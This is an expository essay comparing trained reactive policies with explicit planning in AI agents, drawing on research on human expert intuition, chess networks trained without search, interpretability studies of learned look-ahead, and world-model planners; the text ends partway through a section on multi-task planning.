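# When learned intuition without explicit planning can be trusted in AI agents

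## Expert intuition and learned policies

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the driving system of a robot or a language model that operates a computer. Some agents react, using a trained neural network to turn an observation into an action without predicting what the action would lead to. Others plan by predicting the results of several actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. People do both. A chess master may see a good move at a glance, which psychologists call intuition, or spend twenty minutes calculating. Psychologists have studied for decades when such quick judgments turn out right, and their findings are a natural starting point for asking when a purely reactive agent deserves trust.

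In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked the human version of this question: "Under what conditions are the intuitions of professionals worthy of trust?" Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that, to judge an intuition, one should look at where the person learned it and pay little attention to how sure the person feels.

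### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accepted a definition of intuition by the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, from his 1992 paper *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition on this account is nothing more than recognition, like recognising a friend's face without being able to list the features that identify it. Kahneman and Klein cite nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with a developing infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers who took them through particular cases drew out a set of cues. Some of these were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

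Simon also expressed the idea in computing terms, using "productions", which are rules that pair a condition with an action, such as "if these symptoms appear, make this diagnosis". A large store of such rules, indexed by their conditions, can produce expert behaviour, though Simon expected a full expert to combine the rules with analysis. His example was a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once, moving quickly and hardly looking ahead. Simon wrote that this play is only a little weaker than the same master's tournament play.

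Klein's evidence came from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), for which the researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about challenging incidents. They identified 156 decision points in 32 incidents, moments when the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way, without considering an alternative. Officers compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of the points. They made more than three quarters of the decisions in under a minute, and rarely thought of themselves as having decided anything.

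In one incident, a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and went beyond anything the local crews had dealt with. Officers there matched the situation to a familiar type at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in all the other incidents. When they did not recognize the situation, they deliberated, mostly in groups, or had to invent a course of action.

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, the commander matches the scene to a type, using the goals, the visible cues and an understanding of what is causing what. The type comes with expectations and a short list of actions, the most typical first. If the match is good, the commander simply acts. If the match is doubtful, the commander imagines carrying out the first action, then takes it, adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next.

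Two of the incidents illustrate these parts. In the first, an officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water did little, and the room grew very hot and oddly quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but the researchers thought it came from a mismatch between the scene and what such fires normally do. In the second, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness and saw that it would strain her back. He then considered a second device and a different way of using it before choosing a fourth option, a ladder belt, all in less than a minute. She slipped through the belt, and a crew below caught her.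 He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

The study recorded how officers decided but did not test whether they decided well. Officers gave their accounts from memory, sometimes years later, and the researchers inferred many of the alternatives. The interviews are good evidence that experts often act without comparing options, but evidence that acting this way tends to succeed has to come from elsewhere.

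As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped choose candidates for officer training, using interviews and field tests. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one test in which eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt that they had seen each man's true nature. Every few months the officer school reported how the cadets had done, and the assessors' forecasts turned out to be better than blind guesses, "but not by much". Yet the assessors felt just as certain about the next batch of candidates. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, in which people remain confident in a particular judgment despite good evidence that judgments of that kind are nearly worthless.

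### What skill requires

If intuition is recognition, it depends on the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for intuitive skill: there must be something to recognise, and the person must have had a chance to learn it.

For intuition to be trusted, the environment must have sufficient validity, meaning a stable relation between observable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. A building about to collapse very likely shows early signs, and so does an infant about to fall ill. The public has no such signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them. Long-range political forecasting looks just as hopeless, since the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can be valid and still uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they bet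 better because they have learned to read the information in the cards and the betting.

The person also needs prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to learn the cues. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Estimates for chess masters reach 10,000 hours, while a small child can learn to tell dogs from cats after seeing relatively few examples.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) separates the two requirements, a regularity to learn and feedback to learn it from. Someone who guesses coin flips gets instant, perfect feedback but never improves, because there is no pattern to learn. A clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether a diagnosis was right, and so could fail to learn even a real regularity. In "wicked" settings, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman's army unit did get feedback, though slowly. Its bigger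 problem was that watching a man for an hour at a wall revealed very little about how he would lead in combat.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already linked expertise to the type of task. His review found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The favourable tasks tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to involve things that don't change. That last feature looks less essential, since skilled fire commanders deal with fires that change by the minute. Shanteau's lists also help explain why researchers had disagreed about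 experts, since those studying decisions had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, while those studying cognition had looked at fields like physics.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a job's tasks but not others, and they believe it is the norm. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well how a company's business will do but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. So it makes more sense to assess a professional's intuition task by task than in general, and the same will be true of machines.

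Kahneman and Klein treat awareness of one's own limits as a mark of genuine expertise, though not as a condition for acquiring skill. They observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests for judgments outside their field. But they reject the feeling of confidence as evidence of accuracy. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak information can be very consistent. People are much better at noticing that a situation is odd, as the officer in the burning house did, than at sensing that their own answer is wrong.

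### Policies, models and plans

The machine terms are easiest to define with a small example. Suppose a robot carries medicines through a hospital basement. At one junction it can turn left into a corridor that reaches the lift in 20 seconds, or right onto a detour that takes 50. Sometimes laundry trolleys block the far end of the left corridor, out of sight of the junction. If the robot has turned left, it then has to come back and take the detour, which makes the whole trip 90 seconds.

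A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each observation. The notation π(a | o) means the probability of action a given observation o. A *reactive policy* is a learned policy that chooses an action without comparing predicted outcomes at the time of decision. For example, it might take the camera image of the junction and output "left". It closely resembles Simon's production, except that its rule comes from training instead of being written by a person. "Learned intuition" here means the competence of such a policy.

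*Imitation learning* is one way to train a reactive policy, using an expert's recorded behaviour. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*. Suppose a porter steers the robot by remote control for a month, and the recorder pairs each camera image oᵢ with the porter's command aᵢ. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) over all the records, so that it gives high probability to whatever the porter did. If the porter turned left on 95 of 100 visits that looked alike, the best-fitting policy turns left with probability 0.95. Training doesn't take trip times into account, so the clone copies the porter's bad habits as well as the sensible choices. If the clone makes a wrong turn into a corridor where the porter never drove, it has no records to go by and may well err again, which is called *compounding error*.

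The robot could instead learn from its own trips. *Model-free reinforcement learning* trains a policy, or an estimate of how good each action is, directly from experience and without a separate model of the world. A simple version keeps an estimated trip time for each turn at the junction and corrects it after every trip:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (measured time − old estimate)

Here α is a small step size, say 0.1. If trolleys block the left corridor on one trip in ten, turning left takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 seconds on average. The estimate settles near 27, well under 50, so the policy turns left, even though it contains no map and no representation of trolleys.

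A *world model* predicts what follows from an action in a given state. It can be supplied, like a floor plan with travel times, or learned, like a network trained to predict the next camera image from the current image and the steering command. *Explicit planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of candidate actions at the time of decision. If p is the chance that trolleys block the corridor, a planner at the junction calculates an expected time of 20 × (1 − p) + 90 × p, or 20 + 70p seconds, for the left turn and compares it with 50 seconds for the right. It chooses left if p is below 3/7, about 43 per cent.

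Now suppose the laundry says its trolleys will stand in the corridor all day. A planner that can use the message sets p to 1, compares 90 seconds with 50, and turns right. The model-free learner, starting from an estimate of 27, needs five blocked trips in a row before the estimate passes 50. If its training has ended, it keeps turning left indefinitely. But if the robot had met many such messages during training, a reactive policy could turn right just as promptly. The range and frequency of situations in the training data is the *training distribution*, and a situation outside it is *out of distribution*. The planner can also choose wrongly if its value of p is wrong, however carefully it compares the times.

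"Model-free" describes how an agent learned, and "reactive" describes how it acts. The two often go together, but not always. For example, an engineer could run the planner overnight on every junction and every combination of messages, then train a policy to reproduce its choices. This is called *amortized planning*. The agent's training relies on planning, but the agent doesn't plan when it acts.

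These definitions also show that what Klein calls "intuition" includes more than a reactive policy. At most of the 127 decision points where officers matched the scene to a familiar type, they behaved much as a reactive policy would. But the commander on the overpass planned, one option at a time, by predicting what each device would do to the woman before he chose. Some of the success of expert intuition may therefore come from checking options after recognition, a step that an agent with only a reactive policy lacks.

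Language models are harder to classify as planning or reacting, because many of them write out reasoning before they act. If a model steering the robot writes that the left corridor will take 90 seconds today and the detour 50, and turns right for that reason, it has planned, using its general knowledge as the world model. If it writes that the lift is to the left and turns left, it has only reacted. The text alone doesn't show whether a model planned, because it may write down a comparison that had no effect on its choice, or make one internally without writing it down. One partial check is to alter the predicted times in the text and see whether the action changes. Studies of human experts face a similar problem. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain accurately why they decided as they did.

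With the terms in place, the human conditions have fairly direct counterparts.

| In human experts | In a learned policy | For the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficiently valid environment | A stable relation between what the agent observes and what its actions lead to | Views of the junction and messages that carry information about blockages |
| Prolonged practice | Training data or practice runs that cover the situations of use | Trips at all hours, with and without trolleys |
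| Rapid, clear feedback | A reward or correction that follows the agent's own actions | The measured time of each trip |
| Awareness of one's limits (a mark of skill, not a condition for it) | A reliable signal of unfamiliar input or likely failure, and a safe response to it | Stopping to call a porter in a flooded corridor |

### Where the analogy is weak

The amount of practice often limits what people can learn, but it need not limit machines. Larrick and Feiler compare the ideal setting for learning to a video game, which has regular rules and obvious cues, gives instant feedback, and lets the player restart immediately after a fatal jump. A simulator gives a policy the same conditions. A million simulated trips at 27 seconds each come to 7,500 hours of driving, not far from the chess master's 10,000, and a fast computer might get through them overnight. However, the robot learns the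 regularities of the simulator. If the simulated trolleys appear at random and the real ones follow the laundry's timetable, the robot won't learn the timetable from another million trips.

Unlike people, machines also apply a rule the same way every time. The best demonstration is a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein recount. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the records of 861 patients. For each clinician, he fitted a simple statistical formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales, which amounts to behaviour cloning before the term existed. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula kept the clinician's general approach but removed the day-to-day inconsistency.

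This loosens the validity condition somewhat. People struggle to find weak cues and use them consistently, while an algorithm can gain a small but real advantage from them. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found mechanical prediction better than clinical judgment in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein conclude that weak regularities can support an algorithm where they couldn't support human intuition, though its accuracy will be limited. No method works where there is no regularity. A consistent policy will also apply a wrong rule every time. Goldberg's clones had an easier job than a robot has, because a mistake on one patient didn't change which patient came next.

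The third difference is that a policy can learn from copied actions without any data on their outcomes. People also learn from others. Larrick and Feiler point out that people don't have to eat poisonous mushrooms to learn to avoid them, and that medical students start from textbooks built on thousands of past studies. But the students then practise on the wards under correction, whereas a behaviour-cloned policy can be deployed without that step. Judging such a policy therefore requires asking how the demonstrator learned, as well as how the policy was trained. A policy cloned from an experienced fire commander copies habits shaped by years of real fires, while one cloned from a stock picker with a few good years may be copying the results of luck.

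## The case for acting on trained intuition alone

In chess, a policy can learn from an engine that searches through possible continuations and plays far better than any human. A network that learned enough of the engine's judgments might find good moves without searching. Much of the evidence that training can replace planning at decision time comes from attempts to build such networks.

The argument starts from the repetition in planning. The hospital robot's planner makes the same comparison each time it reaches the junction, yet the answer changes only when the chance of a blockage crosses a fixed threshold. If a planner's answer depends only on what it observes, then some rule maps the observation directly to the answer, and a large enough network with enough examples might learn that rule. The network would then act in a fraction of the time planning takes. Its training could use far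 more computation than any single decision allows. And if it trained on real outcomes, it would have no world model whose errors could affect its decisions.

Nobody can train a network on every chess position, and almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. A network that plays well must therefore have learned something more general than a list of answers.

### Turning search into intuition

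Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, one of the strongest engines. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move, which gave 15.3 billion labels. Stockfish gives its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted a score of c centipawns with a standard formula:

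winning chance in per cent = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

A one-pawn advantage (c = 100) converts to a win percentage of about 59 per cent, and a five-pawn advantage to about 86 per cent.

The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the largest version had 270 million adjustable parameters. It received a position and a move, and predicted which of 128 equal bands between 0 and 100 per cent contained the label. Training adjusted the parameters to put more probability on the right band. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move once and picks the move with the highest expected winning chance, without examining the opponent's replies.

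Stockfish had examined them, though, and each label reflects what it found. If capturing a pawn would let the opponent trap the knight that took it, Stockfish finds the trap and labels the capture a poor move. After enough similar cases, the network can give such a capture a low score from the look of the position. Labels for bad moves were valuable. In tests with a small network, a version trained to score every move solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles, while one trained to predict only Stockfish's favourite move solved 65.7 per cent. Most of the difference probably came from the amount of data, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves and only one favourite.

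Memorisation can't explain the results. The largest network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Each puzzle is a position with one clearly best line of play, and the network had to find every move in that line to solve it.

Because this agent compares a score for every legal move, it isn't reactive in the strictest sense. A purer case comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, who trained a network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of continuations and returns most often to the moves that look best so far. If N(a) is the number of times the search visited move a, then N(a)/ΣN is that move's share of the visits. The network learned to predict these shares from the position alone, by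 minimising

−Σ (N(a)/ΣN) × log π(a | position)

where the sum runs over the legal moves. This is behaviour cloning with a more informative teacher, one that supplies a spread of preferences where the porter gave a single command. The finished policy processes the board once and plays the move with the highest probability.

The Elo scale measures chess strength, and a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. In a tournament among programs without tree search, the Chessformer policy reached 2374, against 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. When the program instead looked one move ahead, using the same Chessformer network to evaluate the position after each legal move and picking the best, its rating rose by about 90 points to 2466.

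### What the ratings mean

Ruoss and colleagues described their largest network as playing at grandmaster level. It earned a rating of 2895 against humans in online blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Its rating in a tournament against other programs was 2299, almost 600 points lower. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil a win. Humans and programs rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

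The network did have trouble finishing won games. In an overwhelming position, several moves can fall into the top band, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no memory of its previous move, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish, a search-based planner, choose the move when all of the top five scored above 99 per cent, so the agent did not rely on intuition alone in those positions.

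Blitz also favors a network without search, because human opponents have little time to calculate and must rely largely on intuition. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses the word "master" instead of "grandmaster", noting that online ratings run well above those from in-person games and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours. Miłosz and colleagues found only one record outside online blitz, a short exhibition reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which the released Chessformer network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Master strength without search is still remarkable, but the evidence doesn't support calling these networks grandmasters.

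The tournament against programs better shows how much playing strength the student loses by not searching. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used for labelling, rated 2711. The largest student rated 2299, so it could expect to score less than 9 per cent against its own teacher. An earlier Leela network rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move. Making the student bigger brought diminishing gains, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. Chessformer then did better with fewer parameters and a design suited to the chessboard, so size isn't the only way to improve. But Leela's developers also put Chessformer inside a search, and that version beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

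The case for trained intuition still holds, because many jobs need a good decision more than the best possible one. Simon's chess master played only slightly worse when moving quickly. The gap between the network and its teacher is much larger, but the network would still beat most people.

### The price of the teacher

One objection is that the network's intuition still depends on planning, because Stockfish used planning to produce the training labels. Labeling alone took 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time, or more than 24 years.

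This is true, but amortization is meant to spread a large amount of computation over many uses. At 50 milliseconds per legal move, Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to label a whole position. The labelling therefore took about as much computation as choosing 500 million moves in the same way. Once the network has played more moves than that, it has saved more search than the labelling used, leaving aside the computation needed to train and run it. A popular program could play that many moves quickly, but a robot in a single hospital might never make enough decisions to save computation overall.

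The objection is stronger where no good planner exists. Stockfish can label chess moves because the rules are known exactly and a program can try out any continuation. Decisions in a hospital can't be labelled this way unless someone builds an accurate simulator. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy that only imitates is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. But a policy doesn't always need a planner to learn from, and the evidence from chess suggests that it should also practise on its own.

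### Practising without search

Miłosz and colleagues started from the released Chessformer network and identified two mismatches between how it had trained and how it would play without search. First, it had learned to copy moves chosen by search, some of which are hard to follow up without it. A sacrifice may win only if the player then finds four exact moves. A search finds them and favours the sacrifice, but a network that is likely to miss one might do better with a quiet move. Second, the training games were played with search, whereas a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, which is how compounding error begins.

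Their remedy was to let the network practise under the conditions in which it would play. It played 1,024 games against itself in parallel, without any search. After each move, the program calculated how much the move had improved the player's prospects:

A = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player about to move, with a draw counting as half. After a move, it is the opponent's turn, so 1 − v gives the estimate for the player who just moved. Suppose a player's expected score is 0.50 before a move, and the opponent's is 0.40 after it. Then A = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and training makes the move more likely. If A is negative, training makes the move less likely.

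Practice of this kind can become too narrow. Without a safeguard, the network ended up with 99.9 per cent of its probability on a single opening line. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

Σ π_old(a) × log(π_old(a) / π_new(a))

The penalty becomes large when the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that the original policy favoured. This keeps promising moves in use long enough for their results to affect training.

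After 2,000 training steps, or about two million moves, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on a set of 100,000 puzzles and from 77 to 81 per cent on mates in four. Playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained about 17 points, and the researchers warn that picking the best of many runs inflates this figure.

Self-play also mainly corrected errors where the original network had already given the right move a reasonable chance. It corrected about 41 per cent of the errors where that chance was above 30 per cent, but none of the 390 where it was below 5 per cent. Self-play ran for two thousand steps, which is short compared with the network's original training, so a longer run might correct more.

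A control experiment showed how much the choice of training data matters. The researchers trained the original network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose to 96.8 per cent, a gain about three times that from self-play, but its rating fell by about 260 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to training on a fixed set of outside positions rather than on positions the network reaches in its own games. Using puzzles probably made things worse. Every puzzle contains a winning move, but most positions in a real game do not, so a network trained on puzzles may play for combinations that don't exist. Plenty of practice and perfectly accurate feedback did not prepare it for ordinary play. Anyone who wants to rely on trained intuition has to check whether the training resembled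 the task, and a test made up of hard examples can't settle that.

### Where accuracy falls

An average score over many puzzles doesn't show which positions are hardest for a network without search. Lin and colleagues tested the released Chessformer network on forced mates of different lengths, with 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 5,000 for five. A mate in one ends the game immediately, but the first move of a mate in five has to work against every defence, and its purpose may not appear until four moves later. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network before retraining it. Their longest group contained only mates in exactly five moves, and they counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the forced mate.

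| Length of the mate | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer mates mainly because their opening moves are much harder to recognise. The larger number of moves explains very little of the decline. If the network erred on each move only as often as it does in a mate in one, it would solve about 99.7 per cent of five-move mates by the stricter count.

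Fifty-eight per cent is also surprisingly high for a single-pass policy. It's hard to see how a network could find the first move of so many five-move mates by matching surface patterns, so it may still be planning.

### Planning inside the network

A network that never runs a search program might still learn to do something similar within its layers. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) looked for behavioural signs of this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no planner to imitate. Its network had a memory and ran its central computation three times before each action. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for an agent designed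 to simulate the future.

Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by its effects, such as whether extra thinking time improves performance. When they made the trained agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fixed table of reactions would gain nothing from waiting. The agent also did almost as well with seven boxes as with the four it had trained on. A larger version solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while an explicit tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

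Later researchers used probes and interventions to study how the agent does this, because behaviour alone can't show it. A probe is a small predictor trained to read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the network's choice changes too.

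*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the type of agent that Guez and colleagues had built. Probes found concepts that a planner would need, and the researchers could follow plans as they formed inside the network. When the researchers altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The planning resembled a search that works from both the start and the goal, along several paths in parallel.

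Chess networks have less room for such a process, because they make one pass through a fixed number of layers. Even so, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports look-ahead in a Leela policy network. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Interventions showed that the network used information about future moves. Changing its activity on the squares of those moves had an unusually large effect on its present move, and particular connections carried information from later moves back to earlier ones.

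The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so these results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same type of network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but its look-ahead varied greatly from position to position.

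The network also does not always play the winning move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if its computation stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and 87 per cent involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds, the network played a quiet move instead.

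The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions, since probes could recover a later move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. This information still influenced the network's choice of move. When the researchers cut a single connection that carried it back to the first move, the probability of the correct move in one example fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

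Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was outweighing the look-ahead. That preference helps in most games but leads to the wrong move when a sacrifice wins. They adjusted the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. This is good evidence that caution causes many of these errors, though it doesn't show exactly how the network produces that caution.

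Lin and colleagues found a similar error in a position where White could give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn that seemed to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. Suppressing the network's internal signal for that pawn, while leaving it on the board, had almost the same effect.

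A very small amount of explicit planning would correct many of these mistakes. Besides its policy, Leela's network estimates how likely a player is to win from a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the estimates would have picked the correct move. Klein's commanders did something similar when they had doubts, imagining an action before taking it.

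Some of these networks' skill seems to be look-ahead that they learned in training, so their success is weaker evidence for pure reaction than it first appears. A defender of trained intuition can accept this and reply that the agent still needs no separate planner and still acts quickly. But the user loses control over the look-ahead. Nobody can tell in advance how many moves it will cover in a given position or whether it will determine the move chosen, and giving a single-pass network more time doesn't extend it.

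### Language models without written reasoning

Researchers can test intuition outside games by asking language models to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on chains of simple steps, each of which required retrieving a value and combining it with earlier results. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, failed when one answer required more than about six steps. Written reasoning raised the limit considerably. Newer models can probably manage longer chains, but the result fits the evidence from long mates that immediate answers become unreliable when many steps depend on one another.

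Many practical decisions don't involve long chains. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes a language model that the company AgentBull built for quick judgments. Given a situation and a list of options, it returns a probability for each option without generating any text. In the last stage of training, the researchers ran candidate actions in test environments or calculated their results exactly, then trained the model to predict those results. This applies the method of the chess experiments to everyday software. On DecisionBench, a test with 23,900 decisions, the model was right 78 per cent of the time and came fourth among 61 systems. It typically answered short requests in 36 milliseconds. Predicting the results of actions was harder. Training on outcomes raised accuracy on a fixed set of those questions from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent.

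## The case for planning in unfamiliar situations

Chess suits trained intuition partly because its rules and goal never change, but agents in other settings often get new tasks. Suppose the hospital robot has learned to take medicines to the lift, and the staff now want it to take blood samples to a laboratory halfway along the detour. The corridors and the positions of the trolleys haven't changed. A policy that learned to turn left at the junction will still go the wrong way, because its estimates are for trips to the lift. A planner can use the same floor plan to find a route to the laboratory.

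The main argument for planning in unfamiliar situations is that the dynamics of a world, meaning what follows from each action, often stay the same when the goal or the layout changes. A world model stores these dynamics, so one model can serve many tasks, whereas a policy stores the best action, which may differ from task to task. Designers can give the policy the goal as an input and train it on many goals, but it then needs either to have enough examples of each goal or to generalise correctly to the rest.

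### One planning cycle

Planning is usually a cycle in which the agent proposes actions, predicts and scores their outcomes, carries out the best action, observes what happened and plans again.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built a planner of this kind for a simulated dot that moves between two rooms. One network, h, turns a picture of the rooms into a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Another, f, predicts the next summary from the current one and a move. To score a sequence of moves, the planner predicts the summaries z₁, z₂ and so on, one after another, and adds up their distances from the summary of the goal:

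cost = Σ ‖h(goal) − zₜ‖, where zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The sum includes every step, so a sequence that reaches the goal early has a lower total cost than one that arrives late. The planner tries many sequences and picks one with a low predicted cost. It carries out only the first move, then takes a new picture and repeats the search.

The researchers gave the agent a new task by changing only the sign of the cost. The agent then fled from a pursuer, using the same two networks with no further training. A policy trained only to reach goals has no input for specifying a place to avoid.

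Planning again after each move limits the damage from bad predictions. Each predicted summary feeds into the next one, so errors can grow with the length of the plan. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. A new observation replaces the prediction with the actual state. If the hospital robot turns left and finds trolleys at the far end, it can compare its options from there. Going back and taking the detour will take 70 seconds, so if a porter is already moving the trolleys and needs another 30, it is better to wait. The robot may never have met this situation in training, but it can still handle it if its world model predicts how long porters take.

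### Many tasks with the same dynamics

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) turned the transfer argument into two theorems and built a robot planner on the same idea. In the theorems, C tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics and differ only in their reward, the score that defines success. An imitation learner and a model-based learner each get K training episodes of H steps and must decide in advance how to divide them among the tasks. The imitation learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards. Without seeing an expert, the model-based learner explores, estimates the dynamics, and plans for whichever task it is tested on. The theorems bound each learner's shortfall, which is the expected score of the best possible policy minus the learner's own.

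The first theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, S, and actions, A, in which the planner knows the reward for every task. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it gives these bounds:

planner's shortfall on every task: at most √(H⁵S²A / K)

imitator's average shortfall in the worst case: at least HSC / K, or H if that is smaller

Only the imitation learner's bound contains C, the number of tasks. With 1,000 episodes and 100 tasks, the imitation learner gets about 10 demonstrations per task, and a demonstration of one task may be useless for another. The planner uses each transition it explores, such as a turn that leads to a particular corridor, to plan for all 100 tasks.

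In the worst case for imitation, an agent starts in one of 20 equally likely states and stays there whatever it does. In each state, one of two actions earns a point at every step, and a separate coin flip for each task decides which. If the imitator learns from 1,000 episodes, with ten demonstrations of each task, the chance that all ten miss a given state is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In a state missing from the task's demonstrations, the imitator can only guess, and it is wrong half the time, so on average it loses about 30 per cent of the possible score. If all 1,000 episodes had come from a single task, they would almost certainly have covered every state, and the imitator would have lost nothing.

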